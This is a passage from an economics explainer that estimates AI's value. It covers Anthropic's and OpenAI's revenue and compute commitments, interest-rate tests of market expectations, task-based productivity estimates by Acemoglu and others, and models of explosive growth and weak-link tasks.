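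The $6 trillion is the revenue needed to support expected spending, not a prediction of revenue. A year earlier, Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) put the requirement for 2030 at $2 trillion. *AI demands could drive USD $500 billion annual data centre spend* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that this figure rested on data-centre investment of $500 billion a year, which is the same 25% ratio of investment to revenue. The required revenue tripled because the expected spending tripled. If companies lost confidence and halved their planned spending, the required revenue would halve too, and the industry would look safer on this measure even though its prospects had worsened.

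Damodaran did a similar calculation for the whole industry. He assumed that all companies selling AI products and services have a combined market value of $5 trillion, counting only the AI part of firms like Alphabet. He used a lower margin of 20%, because not every company can charge premium prices. To justify a $5 trillion valuation, the industry needs revenue of $5 trillion in ten years, or more than $8 trillion if it takes fifteen. This is close to Bain's figure, though Bain's calculation requires the revenue about five years sooner. The agreement isn't independent confirmation that so much revenue is coming, because shareholders and builders are responding to the same hopes, and the builders' plans are part of what shareholders are paying for.

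Anthropic's contracts allow a narrower version of the test. The company's $895.4 billion of computing commitments run over about two decades, according to Rijo. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) reports that when the listed contracts came to $630 billion, Anthropic couldn't cancel $441 billion of them, or 70%. It has to pay that money whether or not it uses the computers.

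In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. If it keeps that ratio and spreads the $895.4 billion in payments evenly over twenty years, it will need about $93 billion of revenue a year. If most of the payments fall in the first ten years, it will need closer to $186 billion a year in that period. Both figures are below the roughly $200 billion a year it reportedly hopes to reach by 2030.

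The share price implies much higher revenue. At the same ratio, $1.2 trillion of revenue would take about $580 billion of computing in a single year, and the computing Anthropic has committed to buy would last about eighteen months. So a shareholder who paid the opening price is relying on Anthropic either to sign far larger computing contracts or to earn much more from each chip. Earning more from each chip is possible because computing gets cheaper, but competition may force Anthropic to pass the savings on to customers.

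### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn now

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Four quarters at the latest level would make $68 billion, which can be used to check the run rates that circulated before the filing. *Anthropic's annual revenue run rate reportedly hits $65 billion* (Edwards, 2026) gave a figure for August, in the middle of the quarter, that is close to that total. An outside estimate of $74.1 billion, which Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff shared in July, looks too high.

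Profits are harder to interpret. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports two main causes: $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, the company would have made about $1.4 billion. In July, the research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast a third-quarter profit of over $1 billion, which was right only if those charges are excluded.

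OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so its figures come from leaks and estimates. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites a leaked financial statement for 2025 showing revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. According to the newsletter Augment Pulse, The Information reported first-quarter 2026 revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating loss of 122% of revenue, or roughly $7 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts annualised revenue at over $40 billion by late August, up from $13 billion a year earlier.

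Together the two companies therefore take in roughly $110 billion a year, about 2% of the $6 trillion in Bain's study. Other firms also sell AI, but adding the cloud companies' AI sales would count some revenue twice, as SpaceX's estimate does, because much of that money comes from the developers. Payments to Microsoft made up nearly half of OpenAI's costs in 2025.

Anthropic has to grow by an average of 33% a year to get from $68 billion to $1.2 trillion in ten years. That is far slower than its recent twelvefold growth in a single year. But according to You and Bye, even 100% growth is extremely rare for a technology company with over $1 billion of revenue, and sustaining 33% gets harder as the company approaches the size of today's largest.

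### What seven quarters can show

The seven quarters of results in Anthropic's amended prospectus show that customers are paying, that revenue has recently been about twice the cost of computing, and that much of the growth comes from existing customers. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that a group of existing customers was paying about nine times what the same group had paid a year earlier. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in twelve months.

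The results don't show where growth will stop. By the third quarter of 2026, growth had slowed from 144% a quarter to 47%. If it continued at 47%, annualised revenue would reach $1.2 trillion by the middle of 2028, eight years ahead of Damodaran's schedule. A logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which growth fades as the market fills up, passes exactly through the first three quarters of 2026 and levels off at $78 billion a year. However, Sacra estimated a run rate of $80 billion at the end of October, which was already above that ceiling.

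The curve fit all three points perfectly but failed within a month, which shows how little can be concluded from three points. Using all seven quarters would hardly help, because the company was so small in the early ones that they can't be used to estimate the size of the market.

It would help to know why growth slowed. Mowshowitz thinks that customers disliked some of Anthropic's models over the summer while OpenAI's new one was impressive, and he expects growth to pick up again. He also mentions claims that businesses use less AI in the third quarter, when many people are on holiday. If any of this is right, the slowdown reflects Anthropic's circumstances that summer and isn't evidence about the limits of demand. But if customers left for a rival because of a few weak models, that would also suggest that switching is easy, which would make a 30% margin harder to sustain for decades.

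### What interest rates imply about investors' beliefs

Even $6 trillion a year is only 5% of today's world output, so investors could expect that much revenue without believing that AI will be transformative. Spending on data centres doesn't suggest they believe it either. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI in which automation eventually raises growth to 30% a year. In that model, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion, some thirty times what the five largest spenders will invest in 2026. Investors either doubt the model's premises or don't expect to collect enough of the gains.

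In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed an economy-wide test of whether markets expect transformative AI, using real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). People have little reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, because an extra dollar will mean less to them then, or if they expect a catastrophe to kill them. In both cases they save less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money. A low real rate is therefore evidence against both expectations, but a high one doesn't show which of them people hold.

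A standard formula makes this more precise:

*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *x*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer, and *x* is the yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of catastrophe, the real rate is 3%. If people expect 10% growth, it rises to 11%. If they instead expect a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it rises to 8%. Long-term real rates in rich countries were far below these levels when the three economists wrote, so they concluded that markets expected neither outcome within thirty years. Their argument depends on real rates being higher where people expect faster growth, and they found that this tends to be true when they compared countries.

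The examples assume that everyone is sure of what's coming, but the test is much weaker when people are unsure. Suppose there is a probability *p* that, before a bond matures in *T* years, AI either kills its owner or makes the owner so rich that the repayment is worthless to them. The bond is then worth 1 − *p* times its normal price, which raises its yearly yield by −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*.

| Probability before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
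|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

If most investors thought transformation within ten years was likely, the effect on bond yields would be hard to miss. But a 10% chance within thirty years raises the yield by less than half a percentage point, and ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move it that much. Low rates therefore mean that investors aren't confident of transformation, though they could still take the possibility seriously. A rise in rates would be ambiguous too, because companies that borrow trillions to build data centres push rates up whatever anyone believes about extinction or abundance.

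Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to avoid this problem by looking at changes over short periods. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), they examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a new model makes investors think transformative AI is more likely, long-term yields should rise. On average, they fell by economically large amounts and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated in long-term bonds and appeared in ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected ones and corporate debt.

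In the simple model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the fall in yields means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. Either would be a strange response to technical progress, but bond prices react to surprises, so an impressive model can still push yields down if investors had expected an even better one. Two years also contain only a modest number of major releases, and plenty of other news moved the bond market in the weeks after each one. The result is evidence against the idea that investors grow more convinced of transformation with every release, but it provides little evidence about how likely they thought transformation was to begin with.

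There are also reasons to doubt that expecting transformation makes people save less. The argument depends on everyone sharing in the new wealth. Someone who expects AI to take over their job and enrich the owners of capital has reason to save more now and become an owner. If enough people think this way, they push real rates down, and a low rate could then be a sign that people take AI very seriously. Uncertainty about the future has a similar effect, because people save more in case things go badly.

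Traders have only a weak incentive to bet on transformative AI. This weakens the appeal of prices to economists, which is that traders, unlike people who answer a survey about AI, have money at stake. An investor who is sure that transformation is coming can bet on higher interest rates by selling long-term bonds short, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The bet pays only if other investors change their minds while money still matters. Until then the investor has to keep paying interest on the borrowed bonds, possibly for many years, and many funds would lose their clients long before they were proved right.

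## How do economists estimate the gain from automating some tasks?

Share prices and bond yields depend on what investors believe about AI, but they don't show where in the economy the gains would come from. To find out, economists usually use a task-based model, which treats production as many tasks, each done by people or by machines. They split every job into its tasks, judge which of these AI can do, and estimate how much cheaper it makes them. Anthropic's $30 trillion market estimate reportedly also started from the work its models could do. But a productivity estimate counts only what employers save on that work, not everything they spend on it, as a market size does.

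### Hulten's theorem

The step from single tasks to the whole economy relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When some tasks become cheaper, total productivity rises by the saving on each task, weighted by that task's share of GDP. With one average saving for all the affected tasks, this becomes:

*TFP gain* ≈ *GDP share of affected tasks* × *average cost saving*

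If tasks worth 10% of GDP become 20% cheaper, productivity rises by about 2%. The same calculation applies to the claims-processing job, where AI made a $100,000 task 95% cheaper and the economy gained $95,000.

That gain depended on the displaced worker finding an equally good job. Hulten's theorem assumes an efficient economy, where competition keeps prices close to costs, and workers and machines no longer needed for a task move to their next best use. If the worker stays unemployed, the formula gives the wrong answer.

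The formula is also exact only for small changes. If one task becomes much cheaper but people still need all the others, spending on it shrinks, so further savings on it matter less. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still needs client meetings, review cycles and court dates. Suppose a task makes up 10% of costs and every product needs a fixed amount of it. Even if AI does the task for free, the same output still costs 90% as much, so productivity can't rise by more than about 11%.

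This error is small for most estimates, and the inputs affect the result far more. Korinek and colleagues work through a case in which the formula gives a gain of 3.2% and the exact solution of their model gives 2.9%. Even in their extreme scenario, the figures are 14.4% and 13.4%, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Daron Acemoglu circulated the best-known estimate of this kind in 2024 and published it as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). It takes four numbers:

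1. Tasks that AI could speed up make up about 20% of GDP. This comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who counted a task as exposed if a language model could significantly cut the time it takes.
2. Using AI will be profitable for 23% of those tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of GDP.
3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each task. This is the average of two experiments, one with a gain of 40% on professional writing and one with a gain of 14% in customer service.
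4. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of these tasks, so the total cost saving is 27% × 53.5%, or about 14.4%.

The result is 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years. Many people still quote 0.71%, which comes from the first version of the paper. Changing only the labour share, from 53.5% to 57%, reproduces that figure.

The 23% is the weakest input. Svanberg and colleagues calculated it for computer vision (software that interprets images), using costs at the time. Acemoglu applied it to AI in general and kept it fixed for a decade. The other inputs also describe tools in use by about 2023, and the calculation assumes those tools don't improve. The 0.66% is therefore closer to an estimate of what the AI of 2023 would eventually contribute than to a forecast for AI in 2034.

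GDP would rise by more than TFP, because firms also buy extra equipment. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Acemoglu estimated that GDP would rise by 1% to 1.5%. The difference grows when AI replaces workers outright, because that takes a lot of capital. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP rises by 13% and GDP by 32%.

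### Larger results from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula a few months after he did and estimated a gain about ten times as large. The table starts from Acemoglu's first version and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | From | To | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.7% |
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.1% |
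| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 4.6% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.8% |

The exposure figure makes the most difference. Aghion and Bunel took it from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities a job requires rather than its individual tasks. This is a much looser test, since AI can have an ability that a job uses without being able to do most of the job. Aghion and Bunel also assume that the exposed share of GDP is similar to the 60% figure, which doesn't measure GDP.

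Their change to the profitable share is easier to defend. They assumed that computing costs fall by 22% a year, in line with the recent trend, which brings the share to about 50% after ten years in Svanberg and colleagues' projections. If costs halve every year, the share reaches 80%. For the labour saving, they added an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8%. Acemoglu had left it out because it tested one very narrow task. They also used the gain of about 25% that customer service agents reached after three months with the AI, rather than the 14% gain in the first month.

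Aghion and Bunel's estimates of AI's effect on annual productivity growth range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points, so their figure of 0.68 is one of many possible values. They also compare AI with earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 points during Europe's electricity boom in the 1920s and by 0.8 points during the American digital boom that began in the late 1990s.

In 2023, before Acemoglu's paper, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs made a larger estimate. As Cunningham summarises it, they examined 13 of 39 types of work activity in more than 900 occupations, leaving out outdoor and physical jobs, and assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. They estimated that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work and add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years, or 15% in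 total.

Goldman Sachs's 15% is a gain in labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour, while Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% is a gain in TFP. We can compare all three estimates by the share of the economy's labour that AI saves. That share is 4.6% × 27%, or 1.2%, for Acemoglu and 60% × 50% × 40%, or 12%, for Aghion and Bunel. A 15% rise in labour productivity means that the same output takes 13% less labour, so Goldman Sachs's estimate is close to Aghion and Bunel's.

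The two estimates cover different ten-year periods. Acemoglu's starts immediately, while Briggs and Kodnani's starts only once about half of businesses have adopted AI, and they note that earlier productivity booms began about twenty years after the technical breakthrough.

### How the inputs have changed since 2024

AI can now do far more than it could when Acemoglu chose his inputs. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

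A success rate isn't an input to the formula, but it affects two of them. Suppose a professional charges $1,000 for a project, an AI attempt costs $50 and checking the result costs $100 (all invented figures). The client tries the AI first and hires the professional if it fails. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the average project costs:

$150 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000

At a success rate of 2.5%, the cost is $1,125, so the client is better off without AI. At 21% it is $940, and at 41.3% it is $737, a saving of 26%. AI breaks even at a success rate of 15%. If every project had these costs, the profitable share would have gone from zero to 100% in about a year. Real projects differ, so the share rises more gradually, but it is hard to justify holding it at 23% for a decade.

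Measured time savings have changed less. Korinek and colleagues reviewed field trials and results from leading firms, and their starting values for mid-2026 amount to a cost saving of 26% to 36% per task, a range that still includes Acemoglu's 27%. An analysis of conversations with Claude suggests a saving of about 80%, perhaps because a conversation doesn't include all the work around it.

Workers may save time without producing more. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) compares the large gains from experiments with Danish administrative records, in which Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours. Employers might have kept the gains, so the Danish result doesn't prove that productivity stayed the same. But it gives reason to doubt that an hour saved in an experiment becomes an hour of extra production.

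Some newer estimates mistakenly use a productivity gain where the formula needs a cost saving. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested consultants, data analysts and managers with AI models of different sizes, and projected an average productivity boost of 175% over the coming decade. From this it derived an economy-wide gain of about 20%, which matches 20% × 57% × 175%. But a cost can't fall by more than 100%. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for each task, which lowers the result to about 7%. Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, which gives large improvements more weight, but even that method gives less than 12%. The calculation also seems to assume that firms use AI for every exposed task. If they use it for only 23% of those tasks, which is Acemoglu's figure, the 7% gain falls to under 2%.

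Adoption is still low. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. Since those firms use it for few of their tasks, and only some of the time, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does about 10% of the work in the tasks it affects. They put those tasks at 14% of all work. With labour at 60% of GDP, the formula gives:

0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × (0.26 to 0.36) ≈ 0.2% to 0.3%

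By this rough reckoning, AI had already delivered between a third and a half of Acemoglu's ten-year gain by the middle of 2026.

The table below illustrates what the AI of November 2026 would be worth if more people used it. It is not a forecast. It assumes that AI can do 41.3% of all cognitive work, the same share it can do on the Remote Labor Index. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4% of American workers, so AI could do about 26% of all work.

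| Share of that work where firms use AI | TFP gain at a 26% saving | TFP gain at a 36% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (about the level in mid-2026) | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 23% (Acemoglu) | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 50% (Aghion and Bunel) | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 80% (computing costs halve every year) | 3.2% | 4.5% |

Varying the adoption rate changes the result eightfold, while varying the saving per task changes it by less than half. The 26% could be too high, because freelance projects come with a clear brief, which most office work lacks. It could also be too low, because AI can speed up tasks that it can't finish alone. The table also has the same fault as Acemoglu's calculation, because it holds AI's abilities fixed even though the best score on the index had just risen sixteenfold in thirteen months.

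### Tasks without clear right answers

Acemoglu responds to larger estimates by arguing that the experiments mostly tested easy tasks. As AI Frontiers explains, he calls a task easy when it has an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome, as in transcribing a recording. Diagnosing a cough or choosing whom to hire is hard, because the right decision depends on context and nobody may find out for years whether it was right. AI that learns a hard task by copying people will perform about as well as the average person, so he expects smaller savings on such tasks.

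In the first version of his paper, this argument lowered his estimate of the gain from 0.71% to 0.55%, which has the same effect as lowering the average labour saving from 27% to 21%. Most of his disagreement with the optimists therefore comes from his assumption that AI will profitably take on under 5% of the economy's tasks.

The cost of checking partly supports his argument. If the client in the freelance example had to spend $400 to check the AI's work, the average project would cost $1,037 even at a success rate of 41.3%, and using AI would lose money. Checking tends to cost more when the right answer is less clear.

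Korinek thinks that difficulty is a continuum and that AI will keep moving up it. The Remote Labor Index is some evidence for this, since people have to judge the results. But a client can look at a finished project and decide whether to accept it, which isn't possible with a hiring decision. So the index shows AI moving quickly through the middle of the range but provides little evidence about the far end.

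Acemoglu has changed his mind about part of this. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg that he still expected about 0.55%, and that very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people. The current version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that in October he acknowledged AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that businesses were still slow to use them in production. This argument supports the 23%, which is easier to defend than the 27% or the 20%.

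### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts the savings from AI once it is in use but ignores the cost of adopting it. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along one central shaft. The large gains began in the 1910s, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* accounts for such delays by adding to Acemoglu's framework an adoption timeline based on how the web and cloud computing spread. It projects a productivity gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, according to Cunningham, so more than half of the projected gain comes after Acemoglu's ten-year period.

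The estimate also leaves out new products, because Hulten's theorem weights each task by its current share of GDP, and a product that doesn't exist yet has a share of zero. This could be a serious omission. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* cites 2024 research that found that firms investing in AI grew faster mainly because they developed new products. Acemoglu himself thinks AI would do most good by letting workers offer things they couldn't offer before, and gives podcasts as an example of a new product that greatly expanded the demand for news. Better quality is left out too, unless someone converts it into a cost saving. For example, an AI that catches more mistakes in a contract without saving the lawyer any time adds nothing to the estimate.

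The largest omission from these estimates is probably faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for dismissing it in a single sentence, and argues that even a moderate shift towards research that relies on computing could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out of their numbers, but they expect it to raise growth permanently, whereas the gains from automating production stop once everyone has adopted AI.

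Korinek and colleagues do include research, and find that AI's effect through it hardly matters before 2030. In their model, research receives a fixed share of GDP, so if AI makes GDP 5% larger, the research budget is also 5% larger. That raises TFP growth from 1.00% a year to at most 1.05%. Even in their extreme scenario, the world's stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. But this result depends on how they model the link between AI and research. Physical tasks continue to slow research, and the model leaves out some ways better research could speed up automation itself. They therefore describe their estimate of the research effect as a likely lower bound.

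## What would AI that could do nearly all work be worth?

Hulten's theorem adds up savings on the work people do today, and it becomes unreliable when those savings are very large. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used a much simpler method for AI that could do nearly everything in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He supposed that such AI would raise world output tenfold and calculated that the extra income would be worth $13,500 trillion today. Growth models describe how output could rise that much, and they differ mainly on whether a few tasks that machines can't do would hold back all the others.

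### Russell's $13,500 trillion

The calculation takes two steps:

1. If world output rises from about $75 trillion a year to $750 trillion, the extra income is $675 trillion a year.
2. At a discount rate of 5%, an extra $675 trillion a year for ever has a present value of $675 trillion / 0.05 = $13,500 trillion.

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) gave US senators a figure of about $14 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion) and called the huge investments in AI a rounding error in comparison. In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he put the minimum at around $15 quadrillion. He could have reached the higher figure by dividing the full $750 trillion, rather than only the increase, by 5%, or by starting from a slightly larger world economy.

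Russell's figure for world output is out of date. Output is now about $120 trillion, so a tenfold rise would add $1,080 trillion a year, with a present value of $21,600 trillion. The tenfold rise is harder to check because Russell didn't derive it from what AI can do. It is roughly the output needed to give everyone in the world a respectable standard of living, which he assumes general-purpose AI could produce.

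Russell calls his figure a minimum because AI could do more than raise everyone to that standard. But it is closer to a maximum for the value of a tenfold rise, because he assumes the whole gain arrives at once, with certainty and at no cost. The table shows how the $13,500 trillion changes with other discount rates and with a delay, in trillions of dollars.

| Discount rate | Gain starts now | Gain starts 20 years later | Gain starts 50 years later |
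|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22,500 | 12,500 | 5,100 |
| 5% | 13,500 | 5,100 | 1,200 |
| 7% | 9,600 | 2,500 | 330 |
| 10% | 6,750 | 1,000 | 57 |

The highest value is almost 400 times the lowest, although output rises tenfold in every case. A gradual rise also lowers the value considerably. At a 5% discount rate, it falls to about $7,300 trillion if the extra income builds up evenly over thirty years. A yearly risk of catastrophe has much the same effect as a higher discount rate, so adding a 5% yearly risk to the second row gives roughly the value in the bottom row. Russell's own figure is for AI that people can control, and he doubts that anyone knows how to build it.

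Combining a tenfold rise with a 5% rate is also inconsistent. Output that rises tenfold in thirty years grows 8% a year. If people discount the future by 1% a year, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when their income doubles, the interest-rate formula that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used gives a rate of about 9%. That assumption about income also means that every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, so the first doubling provides 30% of the benefit of a tenfold rise, compared with a ninth in Russell's calculation.

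### Why growth could speed up

In an ordinary economy, lasting growth in income per person has to come from new ideas. People can't become ten times richer just by building more machines. On standard assumptions, doubling the machines while keeping the same number of workers raises output by only about a quarter, because there aren't enough people to make full use of them.

Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do, including building more machines. Doubling the machines then doubles the workforce too, so output doubles. Say that each dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, that people reinvest a quarter of all output, and that 5% of the machines wear out every year. Output grows by

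0.25 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 5% a year

for ever, even if nobody has another idea. If new ideas double what each machine produces, growth rises to 15% a year, and if they double it again, growth rises to 35%. So a steady flow of ideas, which only keeps growth steady in an ordinary economy, makes it accelerate in this one.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* explains that two well-known studies define explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year, a rate that doubles output in under three years. Tom Davidson wrote one of them for Open Philanthropy in 2021. The other is Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2023 review of the arguments, *Explosive growth from AI automation*.

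Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could restore an old feedback loop. For most of history, as Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* describes, better farming methods mostly increased the population and hardly made people richer. More people then had more ideas. The loop broke in the last century or so, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI workers could bring it back, because a richer economy can always buy more of them, and their number can grow much faster than a human population.

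Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that growth could be explosive for a while just because automation happens quickly, even if growth then returns to normal. A tenfold rise in output over nine years, for example, averages 29% a year. After reviewing nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, they conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence isn't justified. The article from the Foundation for American Innovation calls their review and Davidson's report useful as thought experiments but limited in method.

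GATE, the Epoch AI model in which growth eventually reaches 30% a year, turns this reasoning into a simulation. Spending on compute pays for training more capable AI, which can take over more tasks, and for running more copies of it. The extra output pays for more compute. Adjustment costs slow this down by making rapid increases in investment more expensive. The model's results depend on how much compute it takes to automate each further share of tasks, which nobody can measure for tasks that AI can't do yet.

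### What automated research adds

New ideas come from research, and growth models usually describe it with an equation like this:

*growth rate of ideas* = *c* × *R* / *A*^*β*

*R* is research effort, *A* is the stock of ideas, *c* is a constant and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues set *β* at 2.86. With that value, a permanent doubling of research effort doubles the growth rate of ideas at first, but the effect wears off, and in the long run the stock of ideas is only 27% larger than it would have been.

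Suppose AI raises output by 10% and research budgets rise in proportion. The extra research eventually adds about 3.5% to the stock of ideas, and so to output. That pays for more research, which adds another 1.2%, and so on. In total, output rises by about 15%, and then growth returns to normal. The loop fades out in this way as long as the economy depends on human workers. New ideas lead to accelerating growth only if machines also replace those workers.

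AI should automate AI research first, since AI researchers work on computers and can test most of their ideas there. If AI's help made one developer's models improve twice as fast, the equation above implies that the developer's research effort had at least doubled. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, by contrast, research effort across the economy is only 32% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI.

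Even so, doubling the pace once wouldn't make growth explosive, because the effect would fade as ideas got harder to find. If AI research sped itself up, the pace would keep doubling.

Korinek and colleagues choose in advance how many tasks AI will be able to do by 2030 and how well, rather than applying their research equation to AI's own progress. Those choices already include any improvement that AI makes to itself, so a doubling like the one imagined here would be a reason to take their faster scenarios more seriously, not to change the equation.

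Research outside computing may speed up less. A speaker on the podcast Epoch After Hours compares it to improving an assembly line, where more engineers will make faster progress but there is a limit to what any number of them can achieve in five minutes. In May 2026 AI Frontiers reported no clear rise in patents per researcher in the United States and no shortening of drug approvals. Both measures are slow to show change, and drug approvals depend on trials in which patients must take a drug for months or years.

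### The tasks that machines can't do

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth may depend less on the tasks an economy does well than on those that are essential and hard to improve. Jones (2025) calls these essential tasks weak links.

How much a weak link holds back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, every product needs fixed amounts of each task. At 1 or above, there is no limit to how much the automated tasks can make up for the others. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which means that tasks are complements, and output is then

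*output* = 1 / (*share of automated tasks* / *their productivity* + *share of other tasks* / *their productivity*)

If every task starts with a productivity of 1 and AI makes half of the economy's tasks infinitely productive, their term in the denominator falls to zero and output only doubles, to 1 / 0.5 = 2. If AI does this for 90% of tasks, output rises tenfold.

This calculation assumes that workers whose tasks are automated stop working, so the number of workers in the remaining tasks stays the same. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks instead, the gains are much larger (last column).

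| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0.25, workers don't move | Elasticity 0.5, workers don't move | Elasticity 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 4.6 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one, according to Korinek and colleagues, while Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume a value below 0.5 in recent work. The results depend heavily on which value is right. Russell's tenfold rise requires automating 90% of tasks in the second column, but even 99% isn't enough in the first.

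The same arithmetic may explain why a long history of automation hasn't made growth explosive. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks every year, output in the middle column grows by about 2% a year. Income per person in the United States has grown at about that rate since the late nineteenth century, even as electricity and computers spread. Jones considers it possible, though pessimistic, that AI will be like earlier great ideas and only keep 2% growth going for a while longer.

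People can benefit from doing the tasks that are weak links. Jones describes a job as a bundle of complementary tasks, so when AI takes over most of them, the worker can concentrate on the rest and may be worth more to an employer. He gives radiology as an example of a job in which wages can stay high, "at least for a while".

If AI can do the last tasks too, this limit on output disappears. Going from 90% to 99% of tasks automated raises the figure in the middle column another tenfold, the same multiple as automating the first 90%. But workers then lose their protection, because no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs to do the same work.

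Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examine this turning point in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that AI gradually automates more complex ones. If complexity has no limit and enough of the work is highly complex, people always have something left to do, and wages can rise forever. If complexity has a limit, wages collapse when AI reaches it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation displaces workers faster than the economy builds capital for them to work with. The fastest growth in these scenarios is 18% a year, the figure that AI Frontiers compares with Acemoglu's estimate.

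Things that machines can't make would still hold back growth. Russell notes that AI can't create more land or raw materials, although it can use them more efficiently. If a tenth of all income goes to the owners of land and materials, doubling everything else raises output by 87% instead of 100%. After ten doublings, output is half as large as it would have been without this constraint.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

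Korinek, Jones and their co-authors included complementary tasks in a model of the US economy up to 2030. They published it in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, a company that profits if people expect a lot from AI. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and their equations and inputs are public, so readers can change any assumption they distrust.

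The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and those in other occupations, such as building, cooking and driving. AI affects only the tasks of cognitive occupations. When it takes over a task, the money that paid for the work goes to the owners of capital instead, and some of the workers lose their jobs and have to look for work in the other occupations. Demand for work in those occupations rises because it complements the work AI has made cheap. But finding a job in a new occupation takes time, and cognitive wages fall too slowly to keep everyone employed in the meantime.

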